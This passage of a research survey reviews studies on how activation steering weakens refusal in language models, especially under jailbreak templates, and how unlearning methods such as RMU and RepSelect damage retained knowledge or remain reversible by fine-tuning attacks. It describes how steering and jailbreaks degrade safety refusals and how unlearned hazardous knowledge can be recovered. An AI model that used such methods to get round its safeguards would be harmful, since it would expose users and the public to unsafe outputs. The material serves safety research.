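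Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights towards nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, using the usual steering vectors, which are differences between average activations. They then measured attack success (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer) on plain requests and with two simple jailbreak templates.

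On plain requests, steering mostly changed attack success by less than 15 points. With a template, it raised attack success by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The direction of the change often did not match the trait's meaning. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AIs made the models safer.

The cosine with the refusal direction predicted these changes well. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast attack success rose with steering strength, then fitted a straight line to this rate against the cosine. On plain requests, the cosine accounted for 61 to 92 per cent of the variation between vectors. With one of the templates, it accounted for at least 85 per cent in five models and practically none in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Each line was fitted to only nine vectors, but the same pattern across most models and conditions is unlikely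 to be due to chance.

### Why both results can be right

A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction can help predict how much it damages refusal only if the vectors being compared have different cosines. Li and colleagues' trait vectors do, because one group opposes the refusal direction and the other reinforces it. Nearly all random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have cosines within 0.05 of zero, so something else has to determine most of the differences in how much they damage refusal.

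Their fitted lines also allow a rough estimate of the effect of chance overlap. The slope for Llama-2-7B on plain requests is −17.6, so a cosine of −0.016 would raise attack success by about 0.3 percentage points for each unit of steering strength. Korznikov and colleagues measured 4.6 per cent in a newer Llama model. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the models and vector lengths differ, but chance overlap with a single direction appears to be a minor cause.

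The type of attack also matters. Korznikov and colleagues used only plain requests, which the unsteered models always refused. A jailbreak template brings many requests close to the point where refusal fails, so a small push in either direction can change the outcome. In Qwen2.5-32B, the same difference in cosine had more than six times as much effect with a template as on plain requests. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, but within the Qwen family this trend appears only with the templates. On plain requests, the slopes for the four model sizes lie between −20 and −29, in no clear order.

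Li and colleagues tested whether overlap with the refusal direction r causes the change in safety by subtracting from each steering vector its component along r, which leaves a vector exactly orthogonal to r. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25 per cent, whereas it should have eliminated the change if overlap were the whole explanation. Part of the remaining change may be noise, since on plain requests the average change was only 2 to 4 requests in 100 before the subtraction. But with one template, Qwen2.5-14B's average change was 20.6 points before the subtraction and 17.4 after it.

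The cosine between a trait vector and the measured refusal direction seems to work largely as a marker. A trait vector that opposes the measured direction probably also opposes other directions that support refusal. The cosine then predicts the vector's total effect on refusal, while subtracting the measured direction from the vector removes only part of the cause. Wollschläger and colleagues found several orthogonal refusal directions, which fits this explanation. Li and colleagues add that later layers can turn the remaining vector partly back towards refusal.

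This leaves the damage from random vectors only partly explained. Dilution by normalisation would weaken refusal on every request, but it is nearly the same for all random vectors of a given length, so it can't determine which vector breaks which request. Each request activates different features, and a vector's many small overlaps with them could determine this. Such overlaps would also make a vector that breaks one request transfer poorly to others. No experiment has yet separated the two explanations. Repeating the random steering with the normalisation's denominator held fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for single neurons, could do so.

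### Steering for everyday purposes

Developers usually steer models to make a product more useful. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors with this purpose on three chat models. The first makes a model more compliant, and they computed it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. The second makes a model answer in JSON, a structured data format, and they computed it from prompts with and without a request for that format.

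Both steering vectors had their intended effects. In Gemma-7B, compliance steering cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18 to 1 per cent, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON from 69 to 81 per cent. But on 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak, compliance steering also raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent, and JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

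Compliance steering is a weak test of the null model. Its vector comes from a contrast between refusing and complying, so there was no reason to expect it to be random relative to refusal, even though all the instructions were harmless. The JSON vector is a fairer test because the format of an answer has no obvious connection with refusal.

The size of the JSON effect is uncertain, though. On a second set of harmful requests, refusals fell by 10 percentage points in Llama-2-7B, 2 in Llama-3-8B and 15 in Gemma-7B, according to one automatic judge. According to another, they fell by 4, 3 and 5 points. The two judges' results differed widely even without steering, with Llama-3-8B refusing 25 per cent of the requests according to one and 86 per cent according to the other. Refusals fell in all three models under both judges, so JSON steering probably does weaken refusal.

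Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the start of the answer. Steering changed the predicted probabilities most at the first few tokens, where a model typically begins either an apology or an answer. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a model that starts to answer tends to continue. A small shift in the first token's probabilities can therefore turn a complete refusal into complete compliance. Starting with an opening curly bracket would have the same effect, because it begins a JSON answer and leaves no room for the usual apology. Steering could cause harm this way whatever the steering vector's cosine with a refusal direction.

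In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied vectors that researchers had deliberately made orthogonal to refusal. The vectors were meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. One method computes a direction for these false refusals, subtracts its component along the direction for true refusals, and removes the remainder from the activations.

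The steering worked by the usual checks. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose by 9 percentage points, while the safety score on plain harmful requests fell from 0.97 by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. However, when the same harmful requests were preceded by jailbreak prompts, the score was 0.55 without steering and 0.30 with it. In the three other models, steering lowered the score on these jailbreak requests by 0.09 to 0.12. Orthogonality helped a little, since steering with a simple difference of averages lowered the score by 0.15 to 0.28 across the four models.

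Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations. A jailbreak prompt moves harmful requests towards the region of harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also affects disguised harmful ones. The direction for true refusal is measured on plain requests, so making a vector orthogonal to it mainly preserves refusal of plain harmful requests.

### Removing the damage and keeping the effect

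Since the standard refusal direction accounts for only part of the harm, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn a separate direction to remove from each steering vector. They start with a random unit vector r, subtract the steering vector's component along r, and rescale the result to the steering vector's original length. They then adjust r so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. During this search, the output on prompts that call for the steered trait must stay close to that of the original steered model, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. If the search breaks either limit, the method automatically gives that limit more weight.

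They tested the repair on three models and three traits: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the traits and over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The last column shows the change in the steered trait with the learned repair, as a share of the change the original vector produced.

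| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 | 113% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid 13 per cent of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, 15 per cent in Llama and 45 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. The learned direction undid more than 90 per cent in Llama and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. The repair also worked against three kinds of jailbreak that were not used in training. False refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate, even on harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous.

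The repair is less complete at high steering strength. Li and Kasneci's report that attack success stays within five points of the unsteered rate throughout holds only for averages over the three traits. When they steered Llama towards corrigibility at 1.5 times the normal strength, attack success on plain requests was 43.7 points above the unsteered rate with the original vector and 7.1 points above it with the repaired one. With one jailbreak template, attack success was still 12.5 points above the unsteered rate with the repaired vector.

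They conclude that the harm a steering vector does to safety comes from a separable component. This is hard to establish from the table alone, because removing one direction from a steering vector v and rescaling can produce any vector of the same length within 90 degrees of v. Take any unit vector u within 90 degrees of v, and let r point along v − (v·u)u, the part of v orthogonal to u. Subtracting v's component along r leaves (v·u)u, and restoring the length gives a vector that points along u. The search may therefore have removed a harmful part, or it may have found a different vector with the same effect on the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath's work suggests that many such vectors exist.

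Li and Kasneci also tried removing two, four or eight directions at once and found no clear benefit, which they take as support for a single harmful direction. But removing several directions, like removing one, leaves a vector within 90 degrees of v, so it can't produce any result that removing one could not. The comparison is therefore no evidence of how many directions refusal depends on.

Another of their experiments is better evidence for a shared harmful component. The directions they learned for different traits had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84, far above chance. They averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed this average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used in training. The original vector raised attack success by 10.6 points and the repaired one raised it by 4.7, so more than half of the damage came from something the four traits share. Removing a direction learned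 for sycophancy itself brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

Xiong and colleagues repaired compliance steering in a simpler way. They computed a new vector from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals. In Llama-3-8B, attacks using plain requests succeeded 5 per cent of the time with the new vector, 36 per cent with the original compliance vector and 4 per cent without steering. Under an adaptive jailbreak, the rates were 76, 93 and 73 per cent. Of 100 harmless requests, the model refused one with the new vector, none with the original and two without steering. With so few refusals to begin with, it is hard to tell how much of the original vector's benefit in reducing them survived.

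Li and colleagues measured how much subtracting the standard refusal direction improved safety, but not how much of the steering effect remained.

### What the null model predicted correctly

Random steering usually leaves refusal intact. Llama-3.1-8B still refused in more than 95 per cent of the pairings of a random vector with a plain harmful request, although the vector was three quarters as long as the activation. The null model also correctly predicts that a random vector hardly ever points close to the refusal direction.

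No particular vector can be assumed safe. A deployed vector acts on every request users send, so a failure rate of a few per cent per request makes some failure almost certain. More than four fifths of the autoencoder features broke refusal at least once in 100 attempts. Testing a handful of plain requests would miss many of these failures and most of the harm that appears only under jailbreaks. For instance, Li and Kasneci's vector for shorter answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success by 2.2 points on plain requests, but it raised the success of one automated jailbreak by 26 points and lowered that of another by 21.

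Models still lost refusals when the steering vector was exactly orthogonal to the refusal direction, so the null model is also wrong to expect safety from a lack of overlap with that one direction. Vectors computed from real traits don't overlap with it at random, and the sign of the overlap can determine whether steering makes the model safer or less safe.

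## Does unlearning damage knowledge it was not aimed at?

Developers can switch off a steering vector, but unlearning changes the weights, and all of the model's knowledge depends on them. Under the null model, an unlearning update would barely change the retain-set loss.

Gradients for unlearning different facts can overlap far more than random directions would. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) computed the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in a model with about a billion weights. Its cosine with the gradient for the same sentence about Spain and Madrid was 0.84, whereas two random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.00003. The overlap depends heavily on wording. It was about 0.5 for German and Spanish translations of the Paris sentence and weak for Russian and Portuguese ones, so unlearning the English sentence may damage the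 model's knowledge of Spain's capital more than its knowledge of France's capital in Russian. Gradients for sentences about what water contains, which have little to do with capitals, still overlapped by 0.07 to 0.10.

### Directions that forget and retain data share

An update to a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, where each token contributes the outer product of the gradient at the layer's output and the activation entering the layer. Two facts therefore interfere strongly only if both their gradients and their activations overlap, as they do for the sentences about Paris and Madrid.

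Sondej and colleagues measured the overlap in activations using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Their forget set was paraphrased facts from the biology questions, and their retain set was ordinary web text about biology. They computed the principal components of the forget set's activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much the retain set's activations varied along each.

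The paper reports that the top 50 components account for 36.4 per cent of the retain set's variance. This can't be a share of the total, because the paper's own breakdown gives the top 400 components only about 28 per cent. It could be a share of the variance within those 400, which would make it about 10 per cent of the total, but the 30.5 per cent reported for Qwen3.5-9B fits neither reading. Even 10 per cent is about eight times the 1.2 per cent that the null model predicts for 50 random directions out of 4,096.

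They then measured how much of an unlearning update's squared length within the 400 components falls in the top 50. An even spread would put 12.5 per cent there. Standard methods put 33 to 41 per cent there, while the paper's own method, RepSelect, puts about 6 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on forget data, as an attacker might do to bring the knowledge back, put 34 per cent there. They conclude that standard unlearning is both damaging and easy to reverse because it changes the directions that the model uses for benign text and that attackers restore.

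Some of this concentration is automatic, because any update computed from forget data is built from forget activations, and the top 50 components hold about half of the forget set's variance within the 400. Plain gradient descent therefore favours those components unless something corrects for this.

### Damping the strongest components

RepSelect makes that correction before it changes any weights. It adds up the weight gradient over the whole forget set, finds the gradient's 512 strongest directions vᵢ with their singular values λᵢ, and replaces each activation a with

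a′ = a − Σ (1 − λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ)(a·vᵢ)vᵢ

where λₘᵢₙ is the smallest of the 512 singular values. This multiplies the component along vᵢ by λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ. Suppose there are only three such directions, with singular values 10, 4 and 1, and an activation has components 5, 2 and 1 along them and 0.3 along some other direction. Damping turns these into 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.3. The strongest direction held 83 per cent of the activation's squared length before and holds 16 per cent afterwards.

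RepSelect damps the output gradients in the same way. Because the singular values come from the same gradient that RepSelect damps, the two steps together turn each singular value λᵢ into λₘᵢₙ²/λᵢ. For example, 10, 4 and 1 become 0.1, 0.25 and 1. This reverses the order of the top 512 directions.

Taken one at a time, the strongest components appear to be more specific to the forget set than the weaker ones. The ten strongest hold 4.3 times as large a share of the forget set's variance as of the retain set's, and this ratio falls to 1.4 for the weakest hundred of the 400. This seems to contradict Sondej and colleagues, who report these figures but justify the damping by saying that the strongest components are not specific to the forget set.

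Using many weak directions together can still do less damage than using one strong direction for the same amount of forgetting, because forgetting grows in proportion to the step while damage to a well-trained retain loss grows with the square of the step. Suppose a step of length s along one strong direction raises the forget loss by s and the retain loss by s². Along each of 100 weak directions, the same step raises them by 0.2s and 0.1s². Raising the forget loss by 1 along the strong direction alone takes a step of 1, which raises the retain loss by 1. Using all the weak directions instead takes a step of 0.05 along each, which raises the retain loss by 0.025 in total. A variant they now recommend follows this logic more closely. It takes the directions from retain data and divides by the squared singular values, which approximate the retain variances.

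To compare methods, the researchers set the same limit on disruption for each. Unlearning had to stop once the model's next-token probabilities on 128 passages of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.01. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on related hazardous facts and recorded the highest per-token probability it gave to correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on the biology facts, this was 16.8 per cent without unlearning, 14.8 per cent with NPO, a widely used method, and 3.8 per cent with RepSelect. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect reduced the probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best standard method. Without damping, the same procedure failed to unlearn within the limit, which suggests that undamped updates reach it through collateral damage.

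RepSelect grew out of CIR, a method from Sondej and Yang's 2025 paper *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. CIR removes common components completely instead of damping them. It removes the mean and 24 principal components from the activations, and the mean and 36 principal components from the gradients. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that a fine-tuning attack could undo only the forgetting that took place after the retain loss had risen by 0.1 per cent.

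An earlier method, sign-based disruption masking, changes a weight only if unlearning and training on retain data would push it in the same direction. To first order, these changes can't raise the loss on the retain batch used to compute the signs. But like projection against a retain gradient, the method protects other retain data only if their gradients are similar to that batch's.

Sondej and Yang illustrate the weakness with capitals. They unlearned a sentence about Paris, used one about Rome to choose which weights to mask, and measured the damage to one about Madrid. Masking missed some of the damage because the weights that mattered for Rome did not exactly match those that mattered for Madrid. But the damage formed stripes along rows and columns of the weight matrix, as one would expect from outer products. Masking whole rows and columns cut the damage to the Madrid sentence from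 33 to 5 per cent of the desired effect on a paraphrase of the Paris sentence.

### Changing the model instead of the method

RepSelect's measurements don't establish whether the shared directions cause the damage or merely accompany it, since facts that share directions may be alike in other ways too. RepSelect's success doesn't establish this either, because a damped update differs from a standard one in more than its overlap with retain data.

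In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. In every layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. During part of the training, biology articles changed only the reserved weights, and the researchers switched off the reserved part for a tenth of the other articles so that the model learned to do without it.

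Each of the six models was trained in this way for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its steps. Three measures based on final-layer activations showed that biology became more separate from everything else as this share rose, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent.

They then unlearned biology from each model with three methods. The first was a form of gradient ascent on the forget set, the second trained on retain data while pushing the weights away from their starting values, and the third, RMU, scrambled the activations on forget text. They compared the models once the biology loss had risen by 0.4. With gradient ascent and RMU, the retain loss rose about four times as much in the normally trained model as in the most separated models. With the weight-pushing method, it rose 1.3 times as much, and the standard errors overlapped.

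Medicine, chemistry and earth science were a harder test because the unlearning methods never trained on them. Gradient ascent again did about four times less damage in the most separated models, but under RMU there was no clear order in how much damage the models took.

This is causal evidence because the researchers set the degree of entanglement before any unlearning. If entanglement accompanied the damage without causing it, separating the domains should not have changed the damage. However, Wybitul and colleagues point out that their training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models. Location is an obvious candidate, because the procedure concentrates biology in a small set of weights. That might make biology easier to remove even if its activations overlapped with those of other domains as much as before.

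They also trained only one model at each level, and the models fall into two groups rather than forming a steady progression. So the evidence that entanglement worsens the damage is stronger than the evidence that it does so by any particular factor, such as four.

### Damage close to the deleted data

An average retain loss does not show which retained knowledge suffers. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work this out for linear regression, where the model predicts x·θ for an example with features x and the loss is the squared error. To delete an example with features x_f and correct answer y_f, gradient ascent repeatedly applies

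θ ← θ + 2η r x_f

where r = x_f·θ − y_f is the current error on the deleted example and η is the step size. Taking the inner product of both sides with x_f shows that each step multiplies r by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖². Taking it with a retained example x_q shows that the error on x_q changes by 2ηr(x_q·x_f). An example orthogonal to the deleted one is unaffected, and any other changes in proportion to its overlap.

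Now suppose that x_f and x_q have length one and there are many more examples than features. After T steps,

extra loss on x_q ≈ cos²(x_q, x_f) · ((1 + 2η)^T − 1)² · σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers. The extra loss is relative to a model retrained without the deleted example, whose own loss is about σ².

With η = 0.05 and T = 10, the factor in the middle is about 2.5. For a close neighbour, with a cosine of 0.9, the loss roughly triples, from σ² to 3.1σ². For a typical random example in 4,096 dimensions, it rises by only 0.0006σ². Suppose 1 per cent of a million retained examples are this close and the rest are random relative to x_f. The loss then roughly triples for ten thousand examples, but the average retain loss rises by only about 2 per cent, which looks harmless. That average rise is still 34 times what the null model predicts.

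Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in an image classifier. They deleted half of the couches from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and compared several unlearned networks with one retrained from scratch. After gradient ascent, accuracy was 1.3 points below the retrained network's on all retained training images and 33.1 points below on the retained couches. With another method, influence unlearning, the gap was 0.3 points overall and 25 points on the couches. Only 250 of the 49,750 retained images were couches, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose half a point overall.

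Further training on the retain set only partly repairs the damage. Dolgova and Stich analyse this repair step for random-label unlearning, which trains the model on the deleted examples with random labels. In their simplified setting, retain training can fully restore the predictions on retained examples, but the model can still misclassify new examples that overlap with the deleted ones.

They attribute this to the random labels, which differ from what a retrained model would predict. They instead take labels from a small network trained on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones. With these labels, accuracy on the retained couches was 2.2 points below the retrained network's.

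### What RMU's random target does and does not guarantee

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, also relies on a random target. It trains the activations z at one layer to approach a fixed vector cu on forget text and to stay as they were on retain text:

loss = α_f ‖z_forget − cu‖² + α_r ‖z_retain − z_original‖²

Here u is a random vector, c sets the target's length, and α_f and α_r weight the two aims. If u pointed in a uniformly random direction, it would be nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction that matters for retained knowledge.

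But the direction of u is not uniformly random. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing each coordinate of u from the interval between 0 and 1, so none is negative. The product of two independent coordinates averages 1/4, and the square of one averages 1/3. Two independently drawn targets therefore have a cosine of about 0.75, an angle of 41 degrees, in any number of dimensions.

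Even a uniformly random target would guarantee little, because it settles only where the forget activations end up, and other activations may go there too. Suppose a linear layer has to shift its output by t when it receives a forget activation a. The smallest weight change that does this is taᵀ/‖a‖², and for another input b it shifts the output by

t (a·b)/‖a‖²

If b is as long as a and has a cosine of 0.5 with it, b's output moves half as far as a's, in the same direction, whatever t is. Choosing a random target makes the direction of the shift random, but how far b's output moves relative to a's depends on the inputs. A large shift can do harm even if it is orthogonal to everything the model needs, because normalisation then shrinks the original content. RMU relies on the retain term to prevent this, but that term directly protects only the text it is computed on.

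Dang and colleagues found that a single token from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make an unlearned model misbehave. Ordinary retain tests would miss this damage. They compare it to a backdoor, in which a trigger word sets off behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. Their results cover RMU and several methods without a random target. Adding small random noise to the activations on retain text during unlearning made the models more robust.

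The forgetting itself depends on one shared direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that, in a closely related method, using a fixed random vector lowered accuracy on WMDP from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When the experimenters drew a new vector at every step, the pushes in different directions cancelled out and the model failed to unlearn.

A direction that every forget prompt shares is also easy to find. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compared the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model before and after RMU and found that RMU added a large vector on hazardous prompts. Removing its direction (one for biology, another for cybersecurity) recovered about 71 per cent of the lost score on the biology questions and 45 per cent on the cybersecurity ones, so much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

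*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the random direction as unselective and replaces it with one built to weight the features that matter most for forget text. A better direction may make the shift less harmful to a retain input, but the size of the shift still depends on how much that input overlaps with forget data.

The amount of damage RMU does in practice varies widely. In Wybitul and colleagues' small models, it affected the retain loss about a hundredth as much as the weight-pushing method did. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that using RMU to unlearn hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B cut accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent. Both experiments used random targets, so something else must explain the difference, probably the strength of the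 push and of the retain term.

### Do edits to weak components hide damage?

Xiao and colleagues also followed Llama's activations through unlearning and a subsequent fine-tuning attack. Along the strongest principal components, the attack often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change. Along weak ones it reversed much less. Their simplified theory gives the reversed share after T attack steps as

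1 − exp(−kσ²T)

where σ² is the component's variance and k is a constant. If an attack reverses 99 per cent of the change along one component, it reverses only about 4.5 per cent along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, MCU, therefore removes the mean and the strongest components from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss.

To test whether the choice of directions matters, they added MCU, which removes the strongest 32, to a version of CIR and compared it with removing 32 middling or random ones. After the attack, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6 per cent with the strongest directions removed, 36.9 per cent with the middling ones removed and 37.6 per cent with random ones removed. Removing the strongest directions also gave lower accuracy on the biology questions, but the difference was smaller.

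They emphasise how much accuracy rose during the attack, by 5.7 points with MCU and more than 17 with either alternative. About half of that difference is due to different starting points, since accuracy before the attack was 25.9 per cent with MCU and just under 20 with the others. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the lower starting scores don't mean the model knew less. Accuracy after the attack is the fairer comparison, and MCU still does better on it.

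So weak components seem to matter for durable unlearning, but they also seem to hold rare, specific content. In Sondej and colleagues' analysis, strong components correspond to common words and broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", while one of the weakest responds to a laboratory technique for a single strain of rotavirus. Harmless facts that are equally specialised may depend on the same weak components, and damage to such rare knowledge barely changes an average.

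Their measurements support this concern. About 72 per cent of the retain set's variance in Llama lies outside the 400 strongest forget components, compared with 35 per cent of the forget set's. In every layer they report for three other models, retain text activated the weakest of the 400 components more strongly than forget text did. Their argument that RepSelect leaves retain behaviour unchanged requires nearly all the retain variance to lie in the strong components that it suppresses, but in Llama only about 28 per cent does.

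The clearest warning comes from an experiment that raised the limit on WikiText divergence to 0.3, thirty times its usual value. At that divergence, models unlearned with the standard methods still scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on MMLU, about the same as the original model's 0.713. The RepSelect model scored 0.494, although it was no more disrupted than the others by the WikiText measure. MMLU covers 57 subjects, most of them far from biology, so the loss went well beyond the facts that RepSelect was meant to remove.

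When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to unlearning methods without CIR, WikiText loss improved slightly in all six comparisons, but the MMLU score fell in three. It fell from 52.8 to 49.3 per cent with RMU on the cybersecurity questions, and from 56.8 to 52.0 per cent with RMU on a set of historical dates. When they added MCU to CIR, the MMLU score never fell by more than 0.8 points.

Smaller edits show little sign of hidden damage. Up to a WikiText divergence of 0.03, RepSelect kept MMLU between 0.687 and 0.704. At the standard budget, Sondej and colleagues had the edited Llama continue 57 held-out passages of biology text. Its continuations contained 30.8 per cent of the words in the real ones, compared with 31.3 per cent for the original model. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, and a model could lose many rare facts with little change in its score.

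A better test would use questions about rare facts close to the deleted ones. Sondej and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about famous people. It includes 275 questions about other people, which the model should still answer correctly. Sorting such questions by their similarity to the forget set, as Dolgova and Stich did with images, would show whether the damage is concentrated near the deleted facts.

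## Does projecting gradients prevent damage to protected behaviour?

A developer who doubts that an update is nearly orthogonal to the protected directions can make it exactly orthogonal by subtracting the part that lies along them. Suppose a network has two weights, the protected direction is u = (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for a new task is g = (3, 4). Their inner product is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8, so the part of g along u is 4.8u = (3.84, 2.88). Subtracting this from g leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which is orthogonal to u.

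Projection slows learning substantially when the two tasks conflict. Here g and u have a cosine of 0.96, so projection shortens the gradient from 5 to 1.4, and at the same learning rate the new task's loss initially falls only 8 per cent as fast as it would without projection. If the null model were right and the cosine had its typical random value of 0.016, the slowdown would be less than 0.1 per cent.

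### Stored gradients and stored activations

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, describe two families of projection methods. Orthogonal Gradient Descent stores gradients from earlier tasks and makes each new gradient orthogonal to them. Gradient Projection Memory instead stores the main directions of the activations that entered each layer during earlier tasks. If the columns of V are these directions, scaled to length one and orthogonal to one another, the method replaces a layer's weight change ΔW with

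ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. For any input a made up of stored directions, the new change gives ΔW a = 0, so the layer's output for a stays the same. The two-weight example also fits this family, if the weights connect two inputs to one output and u is a stored input. Before projection, the update would shift the output for u in proportion to 4.8. Afterwards it does not shift it at all.

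For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a stored gradient takes 16.8 million numbers and a stored activation direction takes only 4,096. The activation constraint is also much stricter, because protecting one input direction rules out 4,096 directions of weight change, one for each output, while a stored gradient rules out only one. In return, activation projection fixes the layer's response to each stored input, whatever the loss. Gradient projection holds only an average loss steady, so individual examples can still get better or worse.

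Belieni and colleagues' method, Continual Orthogonal Projection, uses stored activations to protect earlier deletions, not ordinary knowledge, during a series of deletion requests. After each request, it collects the layer inputs produced by the deleted text and adds their strongest directions to the protected set, up to 256 per layer in the main experiments. It then projects every later update in full, including the part computed from retain data, because training on retain data could bring deleted content back.

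### A guarantee for small steps and a guarantee for any step

If ΔW a = 0 for all the stored inputs at every layer, an earlier forget loss does not change to first order, but curvature can still change it as the steps add up.

Belieni and colleagues also prove an exact result: the network's output for a protected example stays identical after steps of any size. The theorem has four conditions:

- Training changes only the weights of linear layers, and the method projects all of them.
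- The protected subspaces never lose a direction.
- Each change that the optimiser actually applies satisfies ΔW a = 0 for everything in the protected subspace.
- For the example in question, the input to every layer lies inside that layer's protected subspace.

The proof traces the example through the network layer by layer. The first layer receives the same input as before, and its weight change has no effect on that input, so its output is the same. Attention and other fixed operations then receive and return the same values as before, so the next layer's input is also unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. The argument uses no Taylor expansion, so it holds regardless of curvature.

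Ordinary training easily breaks these conditions. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each coordinate of a gradient by its recent size. On the first step, this turns the projected gradient (−0.84, 1.12) into roughly (−1, 1), which is no longer orthogonal to u because their inner product is −0.2 (cosine −0.14). Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, also changes the output for a stored input. Projecting the optimiser's final step instead of the raw gradient would avoid both problems.

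Truncation breaks the last condition. If the stored directions hold 99 per cent of an activation's squared length, the part outside them still has a tenth of its length, and updates can act on that part. The layer's output then shifts, so later layers receive inputs that differ from the stored ones. The stored directions may cover a paraphrase much less well. If they hold 81 per cent of its squared length, the part outside them has 44 per cent of its length, and the theorem does not limit the effect of updates on that part.

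Belieni and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the conditions. They applied Adam and weight decay after the projection, capped the number of stored directions, and left the token embeddings and normalisation scales unprojected, so their results are evidence about approximate projection. They also measured forgetting on the questions used for unlearning, not on paraphrases.

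### Results in unlearning

Belieni and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, with five requests to delete two authors each. Plain gradient ascent reduced the utility of a one-billion-weight Llama model (a combined score for retained and general knowledge) from 0.599 to 0.159, while gradient ascent with projection reduced it to 0.461. The model trained without projection also reproduced fewer words of the deleted answers, but mainly because it no longer worked properly.

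SimNPO, a variant of NPO that does not wreck the model, gives a fairer comparison. On the RWKU questions about famous people, the model's utility after five requests was 0.620 without projection and 0.720 with it. The model still correctly predicted almost the same share of deleted answer tokens, 42 per cent without projection and 44 per cent with it.

Some differences in these experiments do not come from projection. The first request has no earlier deletions to protect, so the projected and unprojected versions of a method should do equally well on it. But for NPO on RWKU, the model's answers after that request recovered 28 per cent of the deleted ones in the unprojected version and 4 per cent in the projected version, even though no projection had yet taken place. Belieni and colleagues had chosen the learning rate and other settings separately for each version, which probably explains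 the gap. For gradient ascent and SimNPO, the two versions nearly match after the first request, so their later differences are better evidence of projection's effect.

The theorem also does not cover the benefit that projection produced, which was better general utility. Earlier deletions mostly held without projection. Perhaps later requests would otherwise keep pushing along directions that had already done damage. Or projection may help simply by restricting training. The one-billion-weight Llama has 2,048 coordinates in its residual stream, and by the fifth request projection could block as many as 1,024 input directions. Protecting the same number of random directions would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones.

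In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect the retain set itself. At each step they compute gradients on a small batch of retained examples and remove the forget update's component along them. They project in the optimiser's rescaled coordinates so that Adam's rescaling does not bring the overlap back. They prove that a projected forget step of length s can raise the retain loss by at most ½Ks², where K limits how quickly the retain gradient changes.

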